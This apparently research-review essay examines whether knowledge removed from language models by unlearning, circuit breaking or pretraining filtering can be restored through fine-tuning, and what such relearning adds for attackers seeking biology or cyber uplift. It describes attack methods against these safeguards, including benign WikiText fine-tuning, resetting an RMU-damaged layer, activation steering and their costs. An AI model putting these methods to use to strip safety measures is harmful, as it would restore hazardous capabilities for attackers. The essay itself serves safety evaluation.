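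Those 40 facts are less useful to the attacker than they seem. The attacker doesn't know which 44 answers come from facts stored in the model and which 36 are guesses. If a task requires five particular facts from the missing 80, chosen without regard to which are stored in the model, the chance that all five are stored is about 4.5%. The attacker could check the answers or find the remaining facts elsewhere, but an attacker who can easily do that may not have needed the model.

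The example also assumes that partial data works well. That assumption calls for caution, because the attacks in *Distance Is Not Enough* were strong when they used the forgotten examples themselves but recovered far less with indirect substitutes.

### Does this amount to uplift?

Real hazardous facts often depend on one another because they belong to procedures, and someone who understands one step may be able to work out part of the next. A skilled attacker could infer some of the missing facts without the model, so a count of recovered facts would overstate what the model adds. For a novice, subtracting a control model's score can understate it. A control model with good general knowledge of biology might infer the same facts from the attacker's documents, and the subtraction would leave out the help a novice gets from those inferences.

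Deeb and Roger needed independent facts for a clean measurement, and they acknowledge that such facts may not be available for everything a developer wants to remove. They also say their test does not cover capabilities such as writing code.

The larger problem is that the attacker might have looked up the missing facts, as anyone can with the dates in Years. Pretraining data is mostly public text, so a fact a model learned from it was usually public at some point. The test also supplies a well-formed question and four possible answers. An attacker who could write that question could often type it into a search engine instead.

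With RMU, the relearned model clearly produces facts that the attacker's data doesn't contain. Every fact it restores is an addition to the attacker's own documents, but the uplift is limited if the attacker can also search the internet, because the model then adds only what they would have failed to find. That could still be substantial if the source has disappeared from the web or the attacker doesn't realise that something is missing. None of the held-out experiments compares the relearned model with a person who has a search engine, so they establish that the model supplies missing facts but not how much those facts would help.

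## Recovery with harmless or public data

Sceptics argue that an attacker who has hazardous documents could read them instead of training a model on them. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmless text has no such documents. If the model then shows hazardous knowledge that the text could not have taught it, the knowledge was already in the weights, and the attacker has gained something they did not have before. Harmless data is therefore the hardest case for the sceptics. Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts also challenges their argument, but the attacker in that test still needs some of the hazardous data.

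If harmless fine-tuning restores removed knowledge, this may happen without an attacker. For example, a company might fine-tune an unlearned model on its own internal documents and publish the result without noticing that the knowledge has returned. Everyone who downloads the new model would then have access to it.

All of this assumes that a model can't learn the tested knowledge from the text, but sometimes it can, even when the text is harmless. Suppose a developer has removed a model's knowledge of the year a bridge opened, and the test offers four possible years. A book of poems won't help the model answer. A public article on the local railway may not give the year either, but if it mentions that trains crossed the bridge in 1890, the model can rule out any later year. If that leaves two options, guessing between them scores 50% on average instead of 25%, although the model has recovered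 nothing. A control model that never knew the year would gain just as much from the article. Experiments with public text on a related subject therefore need a control far more than experiments with unrelated text do.

### Public text on the same subject

Li and colleagues restored Mistral-7B's WMDP score in an appendix experiment with a cybersecurity corpus that may have been either the harmless retain set or the forget set. Even if it was the retain set, which included text on systems programming, the result is weak evidence of latent knowledge. In an early version of WMDP, nearly half of the cybersecurity questions were in categories covering reading assembly code, program functions and network packets. Text about systems programming could plausibly teach some of these skills, and the appendix describes no control model that would show how much.

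In the same paper, Li and colleagues report a related problem during unlearning. They had collected harmless biology and computing texts to preserve the model's legitimate knowledge, but their method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because a retain set too similar to the forget set could teach the model the removed material again. This suggests that related harmless text works against removal, but it does not show whether the text revives old knowledge or supplies new knowledge.

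Hu and colleagues took more care to keep the answers out of the fine-tuning data. They picked 15 WMDP questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer. For each one, GPT-4 used public articles to write at least 800 words of general background on the names and terms in the question. They told GPT-4 not to include the answer, then removed any text that still did.

They then tested the model on 70 WMDP questions, 40 from biology and 30 from cybersecurity, with the answer options removed so that the model had to write its own answers. GPT-4 graded how well each answer addressed the question, from 1 to 10. One of the unlearning methods was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. After gradient ascent, the average score was 1.27, near the bottom of the scale. After fine-tuning on the public background text, it was 6.2,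 close to the score before unlearning.

Other methods gave similar results. In one set of runs, Hu and colleagues used three methods to unlearn Zephyr-7B, training only small add-on matrices. The methods cut the model's score from 5.92 to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning brought it back to between 5.08 and 5.2.

Part of the rise in scores from 1.27 to 6.2 must come from the model writing coherent English again, rather than from recovering facts. When Hu and colleagues asked the gradient-ascent model about security weaknesses in smart homes, it repeated a fragment of a word and scored 1. The relearned model wrote a general essay on smart-home security and scored 6, one point below the original model. Other relearned answers did address the question. On a basic virology question about why a virus carries its own copy of a certain enzyme, the original model scored 7, the unlearned model 1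 and the relearned model 9. However, GPT-4 graded the answers, so even a high score does not establish that a specialist would find the answer correct or useful.

Hu and colleagues also used WMDP's multiple-choice format to compare different fine-tuning texts on a model unlearned with gradient ascent:

| Fine-tuning text | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| Related background in English | 47.79% |
| Related background in German | 43.76% |
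| Gibberish | 25.05% |
| None | 24.67% |

German text worked nearly as well as English, so accuracy does not depend much on the exact wording. Gibberish had no effect, so fine-tuning alone is not enough. However, a model would also score roughly 47.79% if the background text let it rule out two wrong options per question, as in the bridge example. The German text contains the same kind of background, so its result does not rule out this explanation.

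### The control that WMDP experiments lack

Hu and colleagues did have a control for some of their other tasks. In one task, they trained a Llama-2 model to memorise eight paragraphs from a Harry Potter novel, then used gradient ascent and other methods to make it unlearn them. Next they fine-tuned it on general facts about the three main characters, with no text from the novel. When given the first half of an 80-word passage, the model could then sometimes complete a sentence word for word.

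The control was a Llama-2 model that had not memorised the paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the real text was 0.145 before the same fine-tuning and 0.141 after. The character facts therefore taught it nothing about the wording, so what the unlearned model recovered must already have been in its weights. The controls for two other tasks, which used invented authors and lists of names, also did not improve.

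The WMDP experiment had no such control. The researchers had themselves taught their models the Harry Potter passages, so they could easily use a copy from before that training. Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B had learned their biology in pretraining, and nobody had a copy of either model that lacked only the hazardous material. The WMDP result is still good evidence that removal failed, since Hu and colleagues filtered out the answers and several methods gave similar results. However, it shows less conclusively than the Harry Potter result where each answer came from.

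In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues argue that language-model experiments are hard to interpret because nobody can identify every document that contributed to a piece of knowledge, and because a model may infer something it never read. They therefore studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the unwanted images, which made the right control easy to produce.

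In the main experiment, Siddiqui and colleagues trained a classifier to sort 50,000 small pictures into ten classes, then made it unlearn 500 atypical pictures of airplanes, which models often misclassify unless trained on them. Accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%. When they fine-tuned the model on only the retained pictures, accuracy on the 500 rose to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. A classifier retrained from scratch without the 500 pictures stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

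The retrained classifier, which served as a control, saw the same 4,500 other airplanes in the retained set but did not get better at recognising the odd ones. The unlearned classifier's improvement must therefore come from what it still stored, not from training on those airplanes.

The gap disappeared for typical airplanes, because a classifier can recognise an ordinary airplane whether or not it has seen that particular picture. Similarly, if a hazardous fact follows from general biology, a language model may produce it after harmless fine-tuning even if its developer removed every trace of the documents that state it. Neither unlearning nor filtering can do much to prevent this.

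Siddiqui and colleagues also found a property that predicts which methods fail. If $\theta_P$ are the original weights and $\theta_U$ the weights after unlearning, methods with a small distance

$$\lVert \theta_U - \theta_P \rVert_2$$

were easier to reverse. They designed new methods that push the weights further away, and these resisted relearning much better. This fits the idea that ordinary unlearning leaves the model close to its old state, so that a little training can take it back.

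The experiment is a limited model of an attack. The fine-tuning data was the rest of the original training set, which few attackers would have for a large language model. The restored knowledge was the correct labels for 500 pictures, which is much simpler than anything in WMDP.

### Text with no connection to the subject

Unrelated text cannot teach the answers, so using it avoids most of the problems with controls. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model virology, even if some of them had been about virology. The result is strong evidence that RMU hides knowledge, but it covers only one unlearning method.

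The best-controlled test on language models is the WikiText fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues, which undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged. It also undid circuit breaking that they had strengthened with latent adversarial training, which trains a model not to give unwanted answers even when an algorithm disturbs its activations to draw them out.

Those filtered models are the control that the earlier WMDP experiments lacked, and probably the closest equivalent in language-model research to Siddiqui and colleagues' retrained classifier. If WikiText contained some of the tested biology, the filtered models should have learned from it too. O'Brien and colleagues consider benign fine-tuning an exceptionally easy attack to carry out, because the attacker needs no data on the subject.

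Practice at taking the test could in principle explain part of a rising score, but WikiText consists of ordinary encyclopedia articles and offers little such practice. O'Brien and colleagues also measured the effect of direct practice by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with hazardous biology terms. Both models gained only about two percentage points on the biology questions. They did not run this check on the circuit-broken model, which might have gained a different amount, but encyclopedia articles seem unlikely to have given that model more practice than the questions gave the other two.

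The result favours filtering over circuit breaking on this threat. A filtered model may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning on biology papers, which is a separate test of how much data and computing an attacker needs.

### When harmless text does not work

A 2026 paper, *Beyond Forgetting*, suggests that recovery with harmless data may be less general than it looked. It sorts fine-tuning samples by their relevance to the removed data and finds that the "forget-irrelevant" samples fail to restore the knowledge in the models it tested. This conflicts with a simple reading of Łucki and colleagues' result, that any fine-tuning restores removed knowledge. Both results could be right if some unlearning methods are easier to undo than others. RMU, for instance, changes only a few layers, so a small disturbance might be enough to reverse it.

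*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect largely to shared syntax, meaning similar sentence structure rather than a similar topic. Suppose a developer has removed the answers to questions such as "Who designed the Oakfield bridge?" If the paper is right, fine-tuning on "Who composed the Oakfield anthem?" could help restore those answers because the two questions have the same structure, despite their different topics. This might explain some of the disagreement between experiments on unrelated data, since text on an unrelated topic may still be close in form to the removed text.

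A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues gives this account some support. They trained a Llama-2 model on long lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it began to write "Mark" again. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in only 9% of cases, no better than gibberish, while English lists of women's names without "Anthony" restored it in 20%, so the form of the text clearly mattered. But on WMDP, German background text worked nearly as well as English, despite its different grammar and vocabulary, so syntax is unlikely to explain everything.

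The toy experiment also suggests how a fact can return when it is missing from the fine-tuning data. For any preceding text $x$, the probability of the pair is

$$P(\text{Anthony, Mark} \mid x) = P(\text{Anthony} \mid x)\; P(\text{Mark} \mid x, \text{Anthony})$$

Unlearning lowered both factors. Fine-tuning trained the model only on the first, but the second also rose. Hu and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses the individual words without removing the association between them.

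How well this worked depended on how often the model had originally seen the pair. After 17 steps of fine-tuning, the success rate was 100% when the pair had appeared seven times in the data, 97% for five times, 23% for three and 0% for one. If hazardous facts behave the same way, those that appear often in the training data return most easily, and they are also the easiest to find on the internet. Facts that appear in a single obscure paper would be more useful to an attacker but less likely to come back. Lists of names are limited evidence for this, but researchers could test it directly by sorting WMDP questions by how often their answers appear in a known training set.

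This does little to support the sceptic's case, because if recovery depends on shared form, an attacker still needs no hazardous data, only text in the right form, which may be easier to find than text on the right subject. The explanation is more useful to developers, who might be able to weaken the effect by unlearning each fact in many different phrasings.

### From recovered knowledge to uplift

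Hu and colleagues repeated their experiment on a Zephyr-7B model that they had unlearned with RMU, and found that a model can regain its test score without becoming able to help anyone. The table gives the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions and its score out of 10 for written answers.

| Stage | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
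| After relearning on public text | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After resetting the damaged layer and relearning | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Ordinary relearning recovered 83% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of the lost written score. Most of the written answers were still a single repeated token. A researcher who measured only multiple-choice accuracy would therefore report an almost complete recovery, even though the model would be of little use to someone asking it for help.

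As the last row shows, the model regained 73% of the lost written score when Hu and colleagues set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before fine-tuning. This method requires the attacker to know which layer the developer changed. It also lowered multiple-choice accuracy somewhat, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

When the recovery is real, the attacker with only public resources in the earlier example of two attackers doesn't need hazardous data to restore the knowledge the developer removed. Removing it cut this attacker's chance of success from 3% to 1%, but fine-tuning the unlearned model on public text might bring the chance back to 3%. On those invented numbers, unlearning would hinder only people who cannot fine-tune.

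When an attacker recovers the knowledge using harmless text, a sceptic can no longer object that the attacker already had it, but can still object that the attacker could have found it or that it would not have helped much anyway. The second objection is important because harmless text adds no hazardous knowledge, so the relearned model should know only about as much as the original did. This limits its uplift to roughly what the original would have provided. If the original gave attackers no real advantage over a search engine, even a perfect recovery gives them none. The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately kept theirs weak, so the possible uplift may have been small. It could be large for a much more capable model, and the same failure of unlearning would then matter more.

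An attacker who can download an equally capable open-weight model with its knowledge intact has no reason to recover what was removed from an unlearned one. Recovery with harmless data therefore matters most when the unlearned model is the best one available, which is also when its developer has the strongest reason to rely on unlearning.

None of these experiments had people use the relearned model. To measure the uplift, researchers would need to give people a harmless but difficult laboratory task and divide them into three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and the original model, and one with the internet and the relearned model. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the original model's knowledge helped, and the third group's result would show how much of that help relearning restored.

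## The case that a trained model adds to data the attacker already holds

If an attacker already has every document they need, fine-tuning a model on those documents can't give them a needed fact that the documents lack, so the evidence from held-out facts and harmless text no longer supports the case for uplift. The case then rests on the claim that a model can do something with the facts that the attacker could not do alone, or not as quickly. It can pick out the relevant pages, explain them to someone without the background to follow them, combine steps from different papers, and work out why an attempt failed. A model can also run as an agent and do part of the work itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps.

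An attacker who has all the hazardous documents can still gain from a model trained on them if the model helps apply the information, as a mechanic does for a car owner who has the repair manual. The manual may contain every fact the job requires, but the owner may not know which procedure applies, may misread it, or may not have time to do the work. The critics' argument assumes that the model is more like a copy of the manual.

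### O'Brien's change of view

By autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien considered his earlier doubts about fine-tuning attacks a forecasting mistake and wrote that he had been "over-indexing on the chatbot era of Summer 2025". A chatbot mainly tells its user things, so someone who already has the information has little reason to want one. O'Brien gave himself as a counterexample, since he knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that automates his experiments around the clock.

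Whatever those agents contribute, it can't mainly be the knowledge of how to code. They contribute labour, which can raise a person's chance of success without teaching them anything. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is 2%, a number invented for illustration. An attacker with time for three attempts has a 5.9% chance of success. If agents do the routine work and the attacker can make 30 attempts, the chance rises to 45%, although the attacker knows no more than before.

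O'Brien's example is one researcher's unmeasured impression of his own productivity, and it involves agents that still have their coding knowledge. It is a good reason to think that a capable model can help someone who already has the knowledge, but it doesn't show that an attacker would need a relearning attack to get that help.

O'Brien concludes that developers need open-weight models that can neither learn hazardous knowledge through fine-tuning nor reason about it when a user supplies it in the prompt. The second requirement matters because an attacker who already holds the documents may not need to fine-tune a model that can reason about them. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to stop working as models improve.

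### Whether a stripped model could give the same help

Critics can therefore accept that models help people who hold the data and still deny that relearning matters. A model learns to explain texts, plan tasks and write code during its general training, and developers try to preserve these abilities when they remove hazardous knowledge. Without any fine-tuning, an attacker could put the documents in the stripped model's context, the text it can read while it answers. If the model then explains and troubleshoots as well as a relearned one would, fine-tuning it would be a waste of effort.

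*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gives this some support. It tests whether a model can adapt a laboratory protocol it is given. The 149 tasks come from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. A model has to make the change and adjust the later steps it affects. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, while the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models differed in overall level but not in which areas of biology they handled well, as one would expect if this kind of help comes mostly from general ability. However, the benchmark did not compare a model that had specialist knowledge with an otherwise identical one that lacked it, so it doesn't show how much that knowledge would have added. Even the best model made many errors, and a novice may not notice them.

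Fine-tuning has one clear advantage over reading documents in context, because it can take in far more text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with a context of one million tokens. Beam could read roughly 160 documents from the WMDP biology forget set at once, less than 1% of the collection, so the attacker would need a search tool to choose them.

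If two papers don't mention each other's subjects, an attacker using search could miss a warning in one that is relevant to a step in the other, because the attacker wouldn't know to look for the connection. A model fine-tuned on the whole collection of papers might make that connection. This is the most plausible way relearning could help an attacker more than reading them, but WMDP can't test for it.

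### Reading hazardous text in the prompt

Whether a model stripped of knowledge can still use the attacker's documents depends on how the developer removed that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues ran an "open-book" test in which the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtered models did well, and so did the unfiltered model. Filtering kept the material out of the filtered models' training but did not affect their ability to read. Circuit breaking made models, including filtered ones, much worse at using the passage.

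For a filtered model, this supports the critics. The same models strongly resisted fine-tuning on the entire forget set, so putting a relevant passage in the prompt was a much easier way to get the answer. An attacker who can find the right page would do better to include it in the prompt than to train the model on it.

Circuit breaking gives the opposite result. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage, so the attack restored the model's ability to use the documents, which the documents alone could not provide. In this case, even an attacker who holds every relevant paper gains from fine-tuning, because it gives them a model that can use those papers, although it adds no facts.

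An attacker may not need hazardous data to restore that ability. Fine-tuning on WikiText quickly undid circuit breaking's suppression of stored knowledge, and it might also undo the effect on reading. However, O'Brien and colleagues report the combined test only for their fine-tuning attack, not for WikiText.

The open-book test is a narrow measure of help. A model could pass by matching a phrase in one paragraph to one of the listed answers, without having to explain anything, combine two papers or diagnose a failed experiment. The test therefore shows which models can read the attacker's documents, but not how useful each would be to the attacker as a reader.

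O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in a filtered model that can read hazardous text, provided the developer keeps its weights private. The developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted scientist is using it. With open weights, the developer couldn't enforce this restriction because each user decides what the model reads.

### A comparison that would isolate relearning

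To find out what relearning adds for an attacker who already holds the data, researchers would have to give everyone the same documents and vary only the model. In a proposed design, which is not a published protocol and uses invented numbers, researchers randomly assign people to four groups and give them all the same task. The first group has no model. The second has a stripped model that can read the documents, the third has the same model after fine-tuning on them, and the fourth has a version with nothing removed.

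The table shows possible success rates for two stripped models. The first uses the documents well, as the filtered models did in the open-book test, and the second uses them badly, as the circuit-broken models did.

| What each group has | Stripped model reads well | Stripped model reads badly |
|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | 6% | 6% |
| Documents and the stripped model | 14% | 7% |
| Documents and the relearned model | 15% | 15% |
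| Documents and a model never stripped | 16% | 16% |

The contribution of relearning is the difference between the two middle groups:

$$\text{gain from relearning} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{documents, relearned model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{documents, stripped model})$$

Relearning adds one percentage point in the first column and eight in the second. A researcher who compared the relearned model only with the documents would find a gain of nine points in both columns and might credit all of it to relearning. In the first column, anyone could get eight of those nine points by giving the stripped model the documents.

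The first column would show that the critics are right about relearning, which adds little there because the attacker doesn't need it, but the result would still be bad for a developer. Removing the knowledge has set back an attacker with the documents by only two points (16% − 14%), and that attacker still gets eight points of uplift from a model whose developer describes it as lacking hazardous knowledge. The argument from general ability supports the claim that relearning adds nothing, but not the claim that the model adds nothing.

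Small differences would be very hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a trial with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect would need about 240 people per group to distinguish success rates of 7% and 15%, and almost 20,000 to distinguish 14% and 15%. A trial could need fewer people if it scored how far each person got instead of recording only success or failure.

For the task, researchers could choose a harmless but obscure laboratory technique, remove a model's knowledge of it, and give participants the papers that describe it. They would also have to check that the fine-tuned model could still hold a conversation, because training on raw papers can make a model worse at following instructions. Otherwise the trial might show no gain from relearning because participants couldn't get clear answers.

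### What trials with people have found

Several large trials have tested whether ordinary models help novices with biology. The largest in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of three companies, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

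Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The result is also weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would finish. At the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

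Less demanding measures favoured the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis added after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the likelihood of success to more than a doubling.

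It is unclear how much of this would carry over to an attacker with good documents. Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. People with models started more tasks and submitted their first requests for materials sooner. An attacker who already had the right protocols would be past some of those early obstacles, so the model might help them less. In molecular cloning, the models often proposed wrong sequences and reagents, and people with models requested the correct materials no more often than people without them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn from watching than from text. Papers would not supply those skills, and a model trained on them would not either.

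Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not a worst-case estimate. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and more practised users may get more out of them. But people who used the models more heavily were no more successful in cell culture, so more access alone is unlikely to be enough.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices answered difficult questions and solved problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some novices had access to several models, and others had only the internet. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5.

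One of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, bears directly on people who already hold the data. The researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the underlying method, with up to two hours to study it before six further parts. Participants without models scored 0.582 on average and those with models scored 0.534, a difference that was not significant. This was the only set on which models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper was the reason, because participants who had it needed to interpret a text rather than search the literature.

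This is the best human evidence for the critics. If people with the key document gain nothing from a model that still has its knowledge, they are unlikely to gain anything from one that has lost that knowledge and relearned it. But only about 15 people took part, and some models refused to help. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for one part, so they graded it on seven criteria instead of ten. They also gave the paper to the participants but not to the models, which would have seen it only if a participant supplied it. The model group scored significantly higher on one part, and the other group scored higher on three.

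The other tasks suggest what a model might still offer someone who already has the documents. When participants were asked what help had been most useful, 35% named explanations of concepts, 25% named finding information and 12% named spotting errors. A good collection of documents replaces some of the searching, but not the explanations or the error-spotting. In an automated analysis, the share of written responses with major corrections was 37 percentage points higher when participants had models, which suggests that error correction contributed more than participants realised.

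*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, in which Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights tested whether a pre-release model helped people write attack plans or improve them. They had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group planned with the model from the start, and another planned with a search engine. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The researchers call the first group's advantage "generative" uplift and the third group's improvement "revisionist" uplift.

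They counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale. They found material uplift for radiological plans but none for biological ones. Experts rated 19% of the model's biology instruction as at least equal to an expert's, so high-quality answers did not reliably lead to better plans. After the developers added safeguards, a repeat of the test found no gain above the threshold in any domain. An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model could try to remove such safeguards.

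Of the two measures, revisionist uplift more closely matches the position of an attacker who already has something to work from, but the trial could easily overstate it. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work. Participants also started from a plan they had written using public sources, which is very different from a specialist collection. Gupta and colleagues add that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

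None of the three trials used a relearned model or gave participants a collection of hazardous documents. The virology exercise compares the first and last groups of the proposed design, but with a single paper instead of a collection. None of the trials could have detected the gap between the two middle groups, which measures the effect of relearning.

### Laboratory work and computer work

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the trial by Hong and colleagues with the one by Zhang and colleagues and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the two trials differed in their tasks, participants and measures. But the conclusion is plausible, because a novice in a laboratory has to turn advice into precise movements and judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and a model can't do either for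 them.

Automation may weaken this barrier. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that need both biology and programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models scored 0.778 on one of these tasks, against 0.167 for those without. In a real laboratory, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models also wrote a protocol for joining pieces of DNA and ran it successfully on a liquid-handling robot. The robot replaced the manual skill that a novice lacks, but someone still had to own the robot and stock it with materials.

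Models working alone often score higher than novices who had help from similar models, for example 0.605 to 0.422 on a test of practical biology research, so human involvement may even lower performance. An attacker who let the model do more of the work might do better than one who only asked it questions, at least where the work is digital.

In cyber attacks, nearly all of what a trained model adds to the attacker's data is the ability to carry out the work. An agent can run a command, read the error message and try again within seconds, so it can make many attempts with little effort from the attacker. Developers of open-weight models want to improve these same abilities. Reflection AI, for example, built Beam for coding and agentic work and trained it on software engineering and command-line use. A developer can filter hacking material out of the training data, as Moonshot says it did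 for a recent Kimi model, but it can't remove ordinary programming skill without leaving the model of little use to anyone.

O'Brien's argument about labour is therefore stronger for cyber attacks than for biology, but it is less clear that relearning matters more there. A stripped agent that is good at programming could read a manual on an offensive technique and apply it, so the attacker again wouldn't need to fine-tune. But an agent makes many small decisions in a long task and can't look up each one. A programmer who has to check the manual for every command can finish a short script but will struggle with a large project. If agents are similar, knowledge in the weights could be much more useful than the same knowledge in a folder. Tests made up of separate questions would miss this difference.

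Researchers could measure this more easily than the equivalent in biology. In the proposed comparison, agents would replace people in the three groups that have a model and would work on harmless exercises in an isolated practice network. The two middle groups would then need no volunteers, and researchers could repeat each exercise thousands of times. That could be enough to detect a one-percentage-point gain from relearning, which a laboratory trial with people would probably miss.

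## The case that relearning measures an attacker's costs

A trial with relearned agents would begin after someone had gathered the hazardous documents and trained a model on them. Relearning experiments can also show what resources those earlier steps require. On this view, a safeguard that can be broken is still useful if it forces attackers to find more data, expertise or computing power than they have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

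Suppose an attacker must spend $c_0$ to get hazardous help from the original model and $c_1$ to get it from the protected one. The safeguard stops attackers whose resources $B$ satisfy

$$c_0 \le B < c_1$$

In a hypothetical example, 100 people want to misuse a model that is free to download. One safeguard takes 20 dollars of computing and some harmless text to undo, and 60 of the 100 have the money and skill to do it. Another takes 20,000 dollars of expert work, which only three can afford. The first safeguard stops 40 people and the second stops 97, although both can be undone. These counts may understate the remaining risk, because the three who can undo the second safeguard may be the most capable of the 100.

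This view is compatible with the critics' argument only if the attack needs a lot of data. The critics argue that a relearned model adds nothing for people who already have the hazardous documents, but an attack that needs a lot of computing and very little data leaves the model useful to people who never had them.

### What different attackers hold

The cost of an attack depends on what the attacker has at the start.

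| What the attacker holds | What they still need | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No hazardous documents | Harmless text and the skill to fine-tune | Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles |
| Scattered public papers | Enough papers on the right subjects | Fine-tuning on general medical papers |
| A curated expert corpus | Computing time | Fine-tuning on the WMDP biology forget set |

An attacker can easily get the data needed to undo circuit breaking, since fine-tuning on WikiText was enough. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models, so an attacker who wants hazardous biology knowledge from one of them has to find papers on the subject.

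An attacker with scattered papers could also pay an expert to choose better ones, or find a collection that someone else has posted. Once someone has paid to build a good collection, others can copy it for almost nothing.

### The main test of the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models against an attacker with a curated corpus. They fine-tuned the models for two passes over the 24,453 documents of the WMDP biology forget set, a total of 305 million tokens. This took about 10,000 steps, each an update to the weights based on 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Afterward, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. None of the ten earlier studies they compared with had run as many steps or used as many different examples.

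This attacker had unusually good data, because the test questions and the filter's list of terms came from the same set of papers. The data therefore supplied much of what the filter had removed on the subjects tested. A real attacker's data would probably be a worse match, and the attacker might need more of it to get the same effect.

Another attack by O'Brien and colleagues needed far less data, only 32 questions. It used them to work out how to alter the model's activations while the model processed the prompt, and it left the weights unchanged. The researchers found the attack surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even against the filtered models. It failed in the cloze format, so they suspect it taught the models to exploit the multiple-choice format. That seems likely, because 32 questions can't contain much biology.

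The main attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly 100 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more, so the extra steps alone would stop very few people.

### Whether good data is scarce

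For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main cost. They note that WMDP reportedly cost over $200,000, and suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work. They also think the expertise needed to build a truly hazardous collection may be much harder to find.

The WMDP figure is only a loose guide to what an attacker would pay. It covers three subjects and includes writing and checking the questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The biology texts are existing papers, and the WMDP team shares that corpus with researchers who apply for it, so later users don't pay to build it again. A leaked hazardous collection would be just as cheap to reuse.

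A more serious objection is that most of the text that would restore the knowledge is public, since a filter can only remove what was in the pretraining data. The hard part is choosing the right papers, and this will probably get easier as language models become better at finding and sorting them. O'Brien and colleagues seem to think that a sorted collection would help an attacker, since as a precaution they withheld the documents their filter had removed.

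It isn't known how much the choice of papers matters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the effort of building a hazardous dataset and the effect of fine-tuning on it "is not well understood". *Open Technical Problems*, which shares five authors with *Deep Ignorance*, says it is unclear how much of a barrier the need for training data can be.

Researchers could test this with the harmless proxy by fine-tuning a filtered model on several collections of equal length: random biology papers, papers from a keyword search, and papers that experts picked. If the keyword collection raised the model's score nearly as much as the experts' collection, data would be a weak barrier. If only the experts' collection raised the score, most people without such a collection would be unable to teach a well-filtered model the missing knowledge.

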